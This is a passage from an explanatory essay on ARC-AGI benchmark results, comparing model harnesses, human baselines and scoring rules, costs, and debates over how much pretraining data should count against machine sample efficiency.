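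ARC Prize also tested Astra with PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that lets a model write and run its own programs. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added separate programs to handle combat, predict the patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of a model and its tools, because the people who set the human baseline had no such tools.

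Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even in games they finished. This is still true of programs that rely on brute force, but the best language models tend either to get stuck or to work out how a game functions and then play it about as efficiently as a person. A middling score such as 62.7% therefore probably means that Astra got stuck in many games, not that it played all of them inefficiently. This also gives some support to momom2's complaint, though the cause is how the models play as well as how ARC Prize scores them.

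### Which harness is the fairer test?

ARC Prize favors the Standard harness partly because it makes models easier to compare. If each company chooses its own memory system, a higher score may reflect better text management instead of a better model. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these minimal conditions. The harness provides everything needed to win, and a model can write down any information for later use.

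OpenAI argues that evaluators should test its models the way people use them. It trained the models to keep their reasoning during a long task, and they do so in its products, so discarding the reasoning handicaps them in a way that ordinary use does not. A more basic objection is that the score then depends on note-taking as well as on the ability to learn. A person playing cd82 remembers having wondered about the pattern in the corner, but would have to rely on notes if someone erased their thoughts after each key press.

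Chollet has accepted much of this. In his reply to OpenAI, he ruled out harnesses that developers build for the benchmark or that contain knowledge of its format, but considered general settings fair if every user of a company's models can use them. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought the differences acceptable if companies report their settings and costs clearly. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses.

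According to TNW, the Provider Adapter relies on documented features that any OpenAI customer can turn on. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is misleading when it describes the adapter as proprietary software that rival developers cannot use. Rivals can't apply OpenAI's features to their own models, but they can use their own equivalents under ARC Prize's approach.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because the human players kept their memories and the adapter contains no advice about the games. Neither harness changes the model's weights. What Astra learns about a game stays in the text and stored reasoning of that run, so Hendrycks and colleagues would give it no credit for long-term memory storage.

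### Harnesses built for the games

The argument for general memory features does not apply to software that contains strategies for the games. If the harness contains enough human advice, a model's score may mostly reflect the intelligence of the people who wrote that advice. Chollet made the same objection to crediting a chess program with intelligence.

ARC Prize tested how well such help carries over to other games. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. In a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University, which let the model run code to search its record of past actions. In bp35, it scored 0% with and without that harness. ARC Prize concludes that specially engineered harnesses do not help in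 unfamiliar games.

The Decoder described the example as a contrast between a known game and an unfamiliar one, but tr87 was not among the three games that ARC Prize says the researchers worked with. If they had not seen tr87, the harness helped with one new game and failed with another. That would make such harnesses unreliable, which is a weaker conclusion than ARC Prize's. The tr87 result also shows that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and use the controls.

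Other developers have since reported near-perfect scores on the public games. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, present Schema, a harness in which a model writes the rules of a game as a program, tests the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. They report 99% with two Claude models and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize has not verified either score. If the first attempt at a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with a different model or setting and kept the better result.

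In August, NVIDIA (2026) reported 100% for AVO, an agent system built around Claude Opus 5. NVIDIA describes AVO as general-purpose and says it raised the model's score from 30%. That 30% matches Opus 5's official score on the semi-private games, but AVO played the public ones, so the improvement on the same games may have been smaller. AVO could still be useful, since good software around a model can make it far more capable at long tasks. But ARC Prize measured Astra's 99.9% itself, on games it keeps secret, whereas anyone can study the public games in advance. ARC Prize has even released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human players' moves.

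## What counts as human-level on these tests?

*ARC-AGI-3* reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the people who tried each game finished it. This figure describes people as a group. The human studies show that most people can't finish all the games, so 100% is the wrong baseline for comparing a model's score of 99.9% with a typical person's.

### One person or a whole panel

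Suppose ten people try the same ten puzzles. The first person solves puzzles 1 to 6, the second solves 2 to 7, and so on, returning to puzzle 1 after puzzle 10. Each person scores 60%, but every puzzle has six solvers, so the group scores 100%.

ARC Prize requires two solvers per task in its two newer benchmarks, but a set of tasks could meet that requirement even if nobody could solve more than a fifth of it. For example, ten people could each solve two of ten puzzles, the first solving only puzzles 1 and 2, the second only 2 and 3, and so on, until the tenth solves only 10 and 1. Everyone would score 20%, and every puzzle would have two solvers.

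A panel score is a good check on the test itself because it shows that people can find the answer to each puzzle, so nobody can blame a machine's failure on a broken puzzle. It is a very demanding standard for a single machine, which has to solve every puzzle that any member of the panel could solve.

### People on the grid puzzles

Chollet wrote in 2019 that humans could fully solve his puzzles, based on a panel of three people he described as having high IQs. Each puzzle was solved by at least one of them working alone. He also thought a typical person could solve most of the evaluation puzzles without practice, but he had not confirmed this with a large sample. The scores of 97% and 98% on the secret puzzles came from two people. Chollet and colleagues associate scores that high with people "at the higher end of the intelligence distribution".

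A New York University team later ran a much larger study. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, tested 1,729 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Most participants got five puzzles drawn at random from the 800 public ones in ARC-AGI-1. They had three attempts at each and learned after every attempt whether it was right. The pay was $10, with a possible $1 bonus. Ten to twelve people tried each puzzle on average, with these results:

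| | Training puzzles | Public evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average score after one attempt | 59.9% | 47.8% |
| Average score after two attempts | 72.6% | 60.2% |
| Average score after three attempts | 76.2% | 64.2% |
| Puzzles that at least one person solved in three attempts | 98.8% | 98.8% |

ARC Prize allows models two attempts, so 60.2% is the closest human score to compare with theirs. The comparison is rough, because models face secret puzzles that are generally harder than the public ones. Human results also varied widely, with about a third of the people given evaluation puzzles solving every one they tried and a sixth solving none. About a quarter of this group dropped out early. If LeGris and colleagues had counted the missing puzzles as failures, the average after three attempts would have been 55.9%, and if as successes, 68.9%.

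People also took longer on the puzzles than the phrase "easy for humans" suggests. *ARC-AGI-3* reports an average of about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task. Participants in the New York study took more than four minutes per attempt on the training puzzles and nearly seven on the evaluation puzzles, although these times include drawing the answer.

LeGris and colleagues distinguish average performance, which depends on pay, time pressure and who takes part, from competence, which is whether people can solve the puzzles at all. They consider competence the more durable measure. They point out that at least one of ten random people from the internet can almost always solve a given puzzle. This is good evidence of what human minds can do, but weaker evidence of what a typical person can do. Someone who fails a puzzle may have been bored, badly paid or unable to find the rule.

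Human scores can also depend on who is tested and how. In *Exploring Human Behavior During Abstract Rule Inference and Problem Solving*, Ahn, Do and colleagues (2026) gave the same 75 ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles to two groups, with up to three attempts at each. The first group, 40 people from a university job board, earned $30 and worked under supervision on a video call. They solved about 90%. The second group, 220 Mechanical Turk workers, earned $5 plus 10 to 20 cents for each correct answer. They solved about 80%, even though Ahn and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved ten puzzles or fewer. The second group also used a different interface, which required switching between the examples and the answer grid. Supervision, pay, the interface and the choice of people could each account for some of the ten-point difference.

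To test humans on ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize brought 407 people to supervised sessions and paid them $115 to $150 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each task they solved. Together they tried 1,417 tasks, with nine or ten people attempting each. ARC Prize kept a task only if at least two people had solved one or more of its test grids within two attempts. Two more testers then completed every task in the evaluation sets. The claim that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-2 is true because of how ARC Prize chose the tasks.

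Two solvers out of ten is a low bar for calling a puzzle easy. If only 15% of people could solve a puzzle, a group of ten would still include at least two solvers nearly half the time.

Several averages for ARC-AGI-2 are in circulation because they measure different things:

- The 62% is the share of successful attempts at all the test grids that people tried, including those in tasks that ARC Prize later rejected.
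- The 66% is the share of tasks that the average participant solved, out of those they attempted.
- The 75% is an average over the test grids in the finished benchmark. For each grid, Chollet and colleagues worked out what share of the people who tried it had solved it.

Some accounts give the human average as 60%, which is probably the 62% rounded. If so, it describes a harder set of tasks than the one models are now tested on. A person who solves one of a task's two test grids counts towards the 75% but has not fully solved the task, which may explain part of the gap between 66% and 75%. The 75% is also probably slightly higher than a new group would score, because ARC Prize chose the tasks partly using these people's results, so tasks on which they happened to do well were more likely to stay in.

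Participants' occupations, programming skills and mathematical backgrounds had no clear relationship with their results. Chollet and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks test general problem-solving.

### People on the games

For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. *ARC-AGI-3* reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's page on the human data gives 458. ARC Prize did not select people for skill at puzzles or tell them that the sessions were related to AI. It paid them $115 to $140 for 90 minutes, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at a game. Staff asked them to wrap up the game after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30.

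Participants tried 414 candidate games, of which 135 ended up in the benchmark. About ten people tried each game, and it could be included only if at least two of them finished all its levels. ARC Prize sent games that failed this test back to their developers.

*ARC-AGI-3* overstates how well individuals do when it concludes that humans can "reliably solve" the games. Players finished the game in 145 (42%) of the 342 attempts at public games that ARC Prize released, or 45% if every game counts equally. All ten people who tried r11l finished it, but only 2 of 14 finished bp35. At least eight of the other twelve completed six or more of bp35's nine levels. ARC Prize scores models on secret games that are harder than the public ones, so people probably finish a smaller share of the secret games.

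A more recent study, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier and colleagues, 2026), recruited 64 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, and asked them to voice their thoughts continuously while they played the public games. The dataset contains 144 successful runs and no failures, so it can't show how often people succeed. The runs took about 950 actions on average, but this is a poor baseline because the instructions prioritized detailed commentary over speed.

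### Setting the baseline for the games

Because ARC-AGI-3 scores depend on the number of actions, ARC Prize also had to decide which person's count to use. Suppose ten people try a level. Six finish it, using 20, 24, 30, 36, 45 and 60 actions, and four give up.

At launch, the baseline was the second-best player's action count, which was 24. ARC Prize left out the best player so that one exceptional run would not set the standard. Since April, the baseline has been the median action count among players who finished. When the number of those players is even, *VISTA* specifies the "upper median", the higher of the two middle counts, which here is 36. A machine that takes 36 actions would have scored 44% under the old baseline and scores 100% under the new one, while one that takes 48 actions goes from 25% to 56%.

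ARC Prize estimated that its April changes would raise scores by only about half a percentage point for both people and models. That was plausible for models at the time because they could finish hardly any levels, but a model that finishes most of them could gain far more.

Leaving out the people who gave up makes the human baseline harder to match. If ARC Prize ranked those four behind everyone who finished, the upper median of all ten players would be 60 actions instead of 36. The machine that took 48 would then earn the maximum of 115% instead of 56%. On a level that most people failed, the median player would not have finished, so there would be no action count for that player.

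The effect is probably strongest on the late levels, which carry the most weight. Only people who complete the earlier levels reach them, so their baselines come from a smaller and presumably more capable group. The baseline for the last level of bp35 comes from two people. When only two or three people finish a level, the second-best player and the upper median are the same person. In five of the 25 public games, so few people finished the last level that the April change probably did not affect its baseline.

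According to *VISTA*, AI GameStore, another collection of games, instead divides a model's raw score in each game by the median person's score. People who never finish a game can still have a raw score, so they can affect the median.

ARC Prize says GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than "the median tested human" on 96% of levels. But the comparison is with the median person who finished the level, who is probably better than the median person tested. This makes Astra's result somewhat more impressive than the phrase suggests. The result doesn't show how Astra would rank against the fastest player on each level.

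### Why most people score below 100%

In the invented level, the three fastest players would score the maximum 115% and the fourth 100%. The two slowest finishers would score 64% and 36%, and the four who gave up would score 0%. All ten players would average about 55%.

That is close to the 48% OpenAI estimated for the average tester on the public games, using ARC Prize's gameplay logs. In the invented level, the six finishers average 91%, so most of the shortfall comes from people who gave up. Scores can fall further in a real game, since a player who gets stuck on the third level also scores zero on every later one. The formula also penalizes slow players more than it rewards fast ones. Someone who takes 60 actions instead of 36 loses 64 points, while someone who takes only 20 gains 15.

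OpenAI had a reason to publish a low human score, because it was defending a model that scored 38.3% with the company's preferred settings. But its estimate fits ARC Prize's published completion rates, and other researchers can check it against the same logs.

The Decoder warned at launch that people and machines were scored on different scales. The human 100% was the share of games that someone had finished, whereas the machines' scores of below 1% came from comparing their actions with those of one of the best players. On a common scale, the average person would have scored well below 100%. The mismatch exaggerated the machines' weakness, but the gap between 48% and less than 1% was still very large.

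Models reached the level of an average person well before that of a panel. On ARC-AGI-1, the o3 preview scored 76% in December 2024, above the 60.2% that crowd workers averaged on the public evaluation puzzles. Models first came close to the crowd's combined result, almost 98% in two attempts, in 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, models passed all three human averages in February 2026, but the best score in September was still 95%. On ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, above OpenAI's estimate for people, even though Astra played harder games.

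### Actions, money and energy

People and machines can also play a game equally well while using very different amounts of resources. In its maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the baseline. ARC Prize accepts that the model surpassed human parity by this measure.

People still cost far less per game than Astra. Astra's runs cost about $17,000 to $50,000 for 55 games, or roughly $315 to $905 per game. ARC Prize puts the cost of a human player at $12.78 per game attempted, which is the $115 fee divided by about nine games. Even Astra's cheapest run cost about 25 times as much per game.

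The comparison somewhat favors people, because Astra finished nearly every game and people often didn't. At the 42% completion rate for the public games, paying people costs about $35 per finished game, including the $5 bonus. Astra's cheapest run cost about nine times that. The true ratio is probably lower still, because people would presumably finish fewer of the harder games Astra played.

ARC Prize notes that most of a participant's fee pays for time and willingness to take part, and suggests the brain's energy use as a closer match for a machine's computing costs. A brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.03 kilowatt-hours in a 90-minute session. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs 0.6 cents per session and less than a tenth of a cent per game. By that measure, Astra's cheapest run cost more than 400,000 times as much. But Astra's price covers hardware, staff and profit as well as electricity,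 while the brain figure covers only electricity. A proper comparison would need Astra's energy use, which ARC Prize does not report.

In ARC Prize's definition of AGI, "as efficiently as a human can" refers to learning, so the natural resource to count is experience, which in the games means actions. ARC Prize agrees, though *ARC-AGI-3* calls it an "opinionated decision" to use one number to represent data, time, computing and risk.

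ARC Prize used cost to compare efficiency on the grid puzzles, because every solver gets the same examples and there are no actions to count. The "efficiency gap" it described in 2025 was therefore different from the one Astra closed in 2026. Others have good reasons to prefer different scales. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* argues for energy, and anyone who defines AGI by economic value has to consider money, since an employer won't replace a clerk with a machine that costs 25 times as much for the same work.

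### What a fair comparison would need

ARC Prize has largely met the requirement for equal instructions. People and models got the same short prompt and list of available actions, and neither learned that the game was an ARC Prize test. However, people saw coloured pictures, while models received text.

The incentives for people and models differed more. People had a time limit and earned $5 for finishing a game, but nothing extra for using fewer actions. Stopping to think left them less time for other games, but it did not put models at a disadvantage. People would probably use fewer actions if they had unlimited time and a reason to do so. A fair test would tell both sides that the number of actions counts, and either remove the time limit or report how long each side took.

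Memory aids are harder to equalise. Even with the Standard harness, Astra could keep exact notes, whereas people had nothing to write on.

Liu and colleagues found that in 50.0% of successful human runs, the player described some part of the game only loosely, for example by saying that an enemy followed the player's path. This happened in 14.3% of successful runs by AI agents with harnesses. One agent, built on Claude, recorded an enemy's patrol route as five exact row coordinates. Part of the difference may come from the way people talk, since few would recite coordinates aloud. But such details are also hard to remember, and pencil and paper might save human players many actions.

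The PRO-LONG harness let Astra write and run programs. To compare people with its results there, ARC Prize would also have to give them the same tools and choose some participants who could use them.

Researchers also need to state which population they mean by "human". San Francisco residents who come to a testing centre for $115, university job-seekers and Mechanical Turk workers may score differently. Burnell and colleagues' proposal to test a representative sample of adults would help, especially if the results showed the full range of human scores, including those of people who gave up. Readers could then see whether a machine had beaten half of all adults or nearly all of them. The human baseline should also come from different people than those whose results decided which games to keep. With a hundred new players per game, far fewer baselines would depend on two or three people.

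## Should data seen before the test count?

Equal instructions, incentives and tools can make a test fair, but they don't account for what each side learned beforehand. A language model and a person may both solve the falling-shape puzzle from the same three examples. The person has probably never seen such a puzzle, while the model has trained on trillions of words and perhaps many synthetic grid puzzles. The two are equally sample-efficient within the task, although the model has used far more data overall.

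In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates that someone who hears and reads 2,000 words an hour takes in about 200 million tokens by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Patel calls this close to a millionfold difference. The difference would be 50,000-fold for a model trained on 10 trillion tokens and would reach a millionfold only at 200 trillion.

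### Experience or prior knowledge?

Patel counts pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general data, as experience. One of his reasons is that models still need a lot of data afterwards. For each professional skill, companies pay hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes, and the model then attempts each practice task hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice. If pretraining only gave models the background that educated people already have, they should need little data to learn new skills.

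*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a post on LessWrong, points out that a leading model can often pick up an invented notation from one example in its prompt, or use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the manual once. This observation and Patel's can both be true, because Patel is describing the harder job of making a model competent in a whole profession.

The post treats earlier data as prior knowledge, which people have too. The reader who answered Yann LeCun about teenage drivers made the same point. The post supports this with a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues removed familiar cues from a simple platform game, for example by replacing recognisable objects with plain blocks. People normally finished the game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers masked the main visual cues together. Most of these changes had little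 effect on a learning program that played a related game, because it had never used the cues. People learn what many of the cues mean in childhood, for example that keys open doors, so the experiment is good evidence that childhood affects how fast people learn later.

Children also take in more than words. The post estimates that by the age of 12, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 15 times as much information as a leading text collection contains. Steven Byrnes, a researcher whose views the post disputes, replied that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are about as intelligent as anyone else. Patel makes a similar argument. Such cases suggest that the volume of sensory data doesn't explain human learning, although blind children still get plenty of experience through touch, movement and other people.

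Byrnes also proposes a fairer comparison between teenage drivers and self-driving cars. Developers could let a general learning algorithm spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then give it 30 hours of driving. He argues that no existing algorithm would then drive like a person. The post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing game-playing system could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, which is less experience than a teenager's whole life. Both claims are predictions about systems that don't exist.

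Chollet's formula counts only information relevant to the task, so most of a model's pretraining data would hardly count for the falling-shape puzzle. Synthetic grid puzzles would count heavily, and so might code that moves blocks of cells around.

Information from pretraining lowers a model's score whether it counts as priors or experience, but it can lower the score more as experience. The value for priors can't exceed 1, which represents the whole solution, while the value for a slow learner's experience can. A model that needed thousands of similar puzzles to learn one idea could therefore score much lower if its pretraining counted as experience.

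Chollet wanted to compare only systems that start with similar knowledge, and wrote that an AI system should not take a test if it has more knowledge than the test assumes. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude every large language model from a test that assumes only core knowledge. These models have produced most of the record scores since 2024.

ARC Prize's definition of AGI covers any skill that people can learn, which makes pretraining hard to disregard. A language model learns English, arithmetic and programming largely through pretraining, so a measure of how efficiently it learned them should count the training data as experience. For a new grid puzzle or game, it makes more sense to ask how much of the earlier data was relevant.

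### What evolution could have supplied

A common defence of large models is that evolution gave people a very long pretraining too. *Rethinking supervised learning* (2020) suggests that training a network from scratch may be more like evolution than like an adult learning a new concept. Jacob Buckman goes further in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, arguing that, under a few assumptions, evolution changes traits in the direction that most improves fitness, much as training changes a network's weights in the direction that most reduces its errors. He grants that the huge number of parameters in language models counts against the comparison.

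Chollet replies that evolution passes very little information from the environment to the genes. It can only record things that affected survival or reproduction and stayed the same for long enough, so it may have prepared people to follow moving objects, but it couldn't have given them knowledge of contract law. He concludes that people can't be born with much specifically human knowledge, and that core knowledge is ancient and largely shared with other species, especially other primates.

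The size of the genome also limits how much information it can pass on. Patel puts it at 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, whereas leading models take up terabytes. Even 3 gigabytes is an overestimate, because each of the genome's roughly 3 billion positions holds one of four letters, which takes only two bits to record. The total is therefore about 750 megabytes. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) concludes that the genome is far too small to specify the wiring of a brain with 86 billion neurons, but could carry compressed biases that make learning easier.

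*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* accepts the limit and describes what a small genome could usefully contain. The possibilities include the general structure of the brain, the machinery for imagining an action's results before taking it, and reward functions, the built-in signals such as hunger, pain and curiosity that mark what is worth learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone, interviewed by Patel, also considers reward functions the brain's main secret.

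Experiments with language models support the idea that a little general preparation can help a lot. In a 2026 experiment described in the post, Lee and colleagues first trained a model on 160 million tokens from cellular automata, grids whose cells change according to a hidden rule. The model then learned from ordinary text about one and a half times as fast as one that started from scratch. Starting with ten times as much web text helped less. The grids contained no words or facts, so the model must have learned something more general, perhaps how to infer a rule and keep applying it.

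Kotar and Tuckute (2025), in *Model Connectomes*, simulated inheritance more directly. Their model received a pattern of connections from an "outer loop" representing evolution, then trained on 100 million tokens. It did as well as or better than two closely matched models on language tasks and on similarity to human behaviour and brain data. Kotar and Tuckute call the work preliminary.

Ordinary pretraining supplies much more specific content. *Towards a neural architecture of language* (2022) objects that pretraining on English will not prepare a model for any other language, while the evolved human ability works for all of them. Models trained on many languages have less of this problem, but they too learn particular words and facts that no child inherits.

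The genome argument rules out the idea that people inherit a large store of facts, but they could still inherit good ways to learn. That possibility does little to defend large models, because Chollet counts good ways to learn as part of intelligence. If evolution mainly made people better learners, then by his definition their ability to learn from less data is a real advantage over machines.

Evolution also gave people large brains, and larger models need less data. The brain has about 150 trillion synapses, which the post puts at roughly 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, one of the largest models. Patel answers with the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to language models in 2022:

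loss = L₀ + A / N^α + B / D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text, N is its number of parameters, D is its number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants. An infinitely large model would have no N term. In a model that balances size and data well, the N and D terms are about equal, so removing the N term would let the D term roughly double without raising the loss. With β at about 0.28, the model would then need about a tenth of the data. That saving is small compared with a gap of tens of thousands of times or more. The constants come from current models, however, so the calculation can't show what a different kind of learner could do.

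### Omniglot and Atari

Some tests avoid part of this dispute by limiting the data a machine may learn from beforehand. An early example is Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In 2015 Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people one drawing of an unfamiliar character and asked them to find another drawing of it among 20 characters. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the researchers' program, which represented each character as a series of pen strokes.

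The program had learned about pen strokes from 30 other alphabets, and the people had been reading and writing for years, so neither was learning from a single example alone. Neural networks later did well at recognising the characters, mostly in easier versions of the test. When Lake and his colleagues reviewed the field in 2019, they found less progress on the other tasks they had set, such as drawing new examples and inventing new characters. They had wanted one model to do all the tasks.

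Atari 100k limits practice instead. A program may take 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, in each of 26 video games, and it usually starts with no experience of any game. It scores 0 in a game if it plays no better than at random and 1 if it matches a human reference score. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) describes that reference as average human performance, but *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) traces it to professional players.

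*Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (2021) reported the first program to beat the human reference on both mean and median. The program, EfficientZero, had a mean score of 1.90 and a median of 1.16, and beat the human score in 14 games. DQN, an older program, had a slightly higher mean but a median of 0.96, after 500 times as much play.

EfficientZero learns to predict what will happen in a game, then uses those predictions to plan. Its successor, *EfficientZero V2* (2024), raised the mean score to 2.43 and the median to 1.29, and beat the human score in 15 games. Scores vary widely between games. In *Asterix*, it collected about 62,000 points, compared with 8,500 for humans, for a score of about 7.5. In *Private Eye*, a game of long searches with few rewards, it collected 100 points, compared with 70,000 for humans, for a score close to zero. A few scores as high as the one in *Asterix*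 can raise the mean far above 1 even when people remain better at many games.

Feigenbaum and colleagues therefore use the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results. By this measure, an established program called BBF scored 0.84 in their tests. Their own MeanQ-BBF, which averages the estimates of five BBF-style networks, scored 0.96 but needed about eight times as much computing. Making BBF's network about five times as large lowered its score to 0.72. All these programs learned less intensively from each step than BBF's best setting allows, so their scores are probably lower than they could be. The scores also can't be compared directly with EfficientZero V2's mean or median.

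Imagined practice complicates the two-hour limit. AlphaZero learned chess and other board games by playing 40 million games against itself. Byrnes would still consider that number an important fact about how it learned even if it had needed only 100 real games to learn the rules and had imagined the rest. Chollet's formula would not count the imagined games as experience, because they add no new information from outside.

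Most Atari 100k programs also start from scratch on each game, so a good overall score usually comes from 26 separately trained models. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports an exception, a single model that reached 110.4% of the human score across the benchmark. In the same paper's tests, STORM, a method that trains a separate model for each game, scored 114.2%. Using one model for many games therefore lowered the score only slightly, but all the games came from the same console.

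### Learning language from a child's share of words

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, limits language models to about as many words as a child hears. Contestants may use up to 100 million words in the standard version and 10 million in the stricter one. The organisers roughly estimate that a child hears 100 million words by the age of 13. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that ordinary large models typically train on trillions of words.

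The conditions are still more generous than a child's. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), a model may read its training text ten times, with no limit on computation. A model with the larger allowance of 100 million words can therefore read a billion words, counting repeats. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) reports that only 39% of the first competition's text was the kind of language a child might plausibly encounter. The rest came from other high-quality collections.

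In 2025 the winner on language tasks in the 10-million-word version was a masked language model, which learns by filling in hidden words. It changed which words it hid as training went on. Other strong entries learned both to fill in hidden words and to predict the next word. Arranging the text from easy to hard, as people often imagine children learn, has brought little improvement. *BabyBabelLM* also cites research on English, French and German in which training on speech addressed to children did not consistently improve models' grammar.

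The 2026 round extends the competition beyond English. Gul, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, announced a new category for English, Dutch and Chinese, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) describes a separate contest for Chinese alone. These contests can show whether methods that reduce the data needed to learn English also work for languages with different grammar.

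With so little data, a model's design has more influence on what it learns. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) argues that such a model's built-in biases, including its architecture and starting weights, dominate the result. A good BabyLM score is therefore weak evidence about how children learn, unless there is independent reason to think children have similar biases. It is better evidence that researchers can replace some data with design. The competition also ranks entries against one another, so winning doesn't mean a model has a 13-year-old's command of the language.

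### Small models that train only on ARC puzzles

Several research groups have applied the same idea to Chollet's grids, using small networks trained without any text. The Tiny Recursive Model has 7 million parameters and improves its answer by repeatedly running it through the same network. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1* (2026). *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports that a simplified version scored 50.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8.3% on ARC-AGI-2. To make up for having few puzzles, this version trained on altered forms of them for 100,000 epochs, or passes through its data, compared with BabyLM's limit of ten.

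CompressARC, which Isaac Liao and Albert Gu published in 2025, uses even less data. It has about 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it trains a new network on that puzzle alone, looking for the most compact description of all the puzzle's grids, including the missing one. It solved about 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation set. Its prior knowledge lies in the network's design, which Liao and Gu tailored to coloured grids.

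In September, the IT company Cognizant reported a much higher score in *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026). Its network, with 75 million parameters, solved about 76% of the same public set with two attempts per puzzle. Training it from scratch and producing the answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. The same approach solved about 17% of ARC-AGI-2. Combining eight separately trained models raised the scores to about 80% and 22%.

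The model is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, but its vocabulary has only 14 symbols. Ten stand for colours, and the other four mark new rows, new grids, and the start and end of the sequence. The model receives a worked pair and a new "before" grid, then writes the "after" grid cell by cell.

A transformer reads a grid as one long line, so the cell directly below another appears one row's length later. A rule such as "move straight down" would therefore look different in grids of different widths. To avoid this, Cognizant labels each cell with its row, its column and the grid it belongs to.

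As in test-time training, the model trains on altered copies of the puzzles, here including enlarged ones. It also learns to predict four symbols at a time instead of one, which raised its score from about 70% to 76%.

The system also has the model answer several altered versions of each test grid, then reverses the alterations to compare the answers. Simple checks remove any answer that breaks a pattern common to all the worked pairs. For example, if every "after" grid is the same size as its "before" grid, a smaller answer must be wrong. The system then ranks the remaining answers by the probability the model assigns to each one across the altered versions, and submits the top two.

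Cognizant trained the model on the worked pairs of the evaluation puzzles, but not on their test answers. The rules allow solvers to learn from those pairs, and test-time training also does this. But a person sees the pairs one puzzle at a time, whereas this model trained on all the puzzles' pairs together for hours. That training may matter a great deal, because the model is given only one worked pair when it answers. From the first pair of the falling-shape puzzle alone, it couldn't tell whether red shapes fall or the biggest shape does. It would presumably have to learn which from the other pairs during training.

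*BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a model with 150 million parameters that solved 29.5% of the same evaluation set, at less than a tenth of a cent per puzzle. Its listed training data includes the public training puzzles and several artificial collections, but not the evaluation puzzles. The data also included private examples, and the models differ in too many ways for this result to show how much the evaluation pairs helped Cognizant's model. Training Cognizant's model without those pairs would be a better test.

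Whether such a model learns from little data depends on whether all its data counts or only the data relevant to the task. The 800 public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 contain about 5,300 demonstration grids, or fewer than 5 million cells even if every grid were the maximum size. If Cognizant's model trained on little else, it took in far less original data than the 200 million tokens a person hears and reads while growing up, so it is more efficient than a person by total data. But almost all of its data was about grid puzzles, which a person can solve without having seen one before, so it is much less efficient by relevant data.

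### Little data or broad ability

So far, no machine has both learned from little data and become broadly capable. The systems that learn from the least data solve grid puzzles, play Atari games or handle a limited range of language tasks. The systems that can also write software, discuss law and learn unfamiliar games have needed far more text than anyone could read. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are good evidence that it learns efficiently within a game, but not that it learns efficiently when its training data is counted.

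The small models' ability is narrow even within grid puzzles. Cognizant's model scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1 but 17% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best commercial models score above 90% on both. Pretraining on broad data therefore seems to help with harder combinations of rules, though commercial models also have far more parameters and computing power.

These results don't show that broad ability requires so much data. Developers have had little reason to economise, because text is plentiful and adding more usually costs less than learning more from each page. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* describes a 2025 experiment in which Yang and colleagues had a model write new documents based on pairs of related documents in its own training data. Adding these documents produced up to about 60% of the improvement in question answering that came from 20 times as much original text. Even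 so, their models trained on up to a trillion tokens, about 5,000 times what a person takes in by adulthood.

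## Do high scores show abstract understanding?

ARC puzzles are scored only on the final grid, regardless of what data the solver trained on or how it found the answer.

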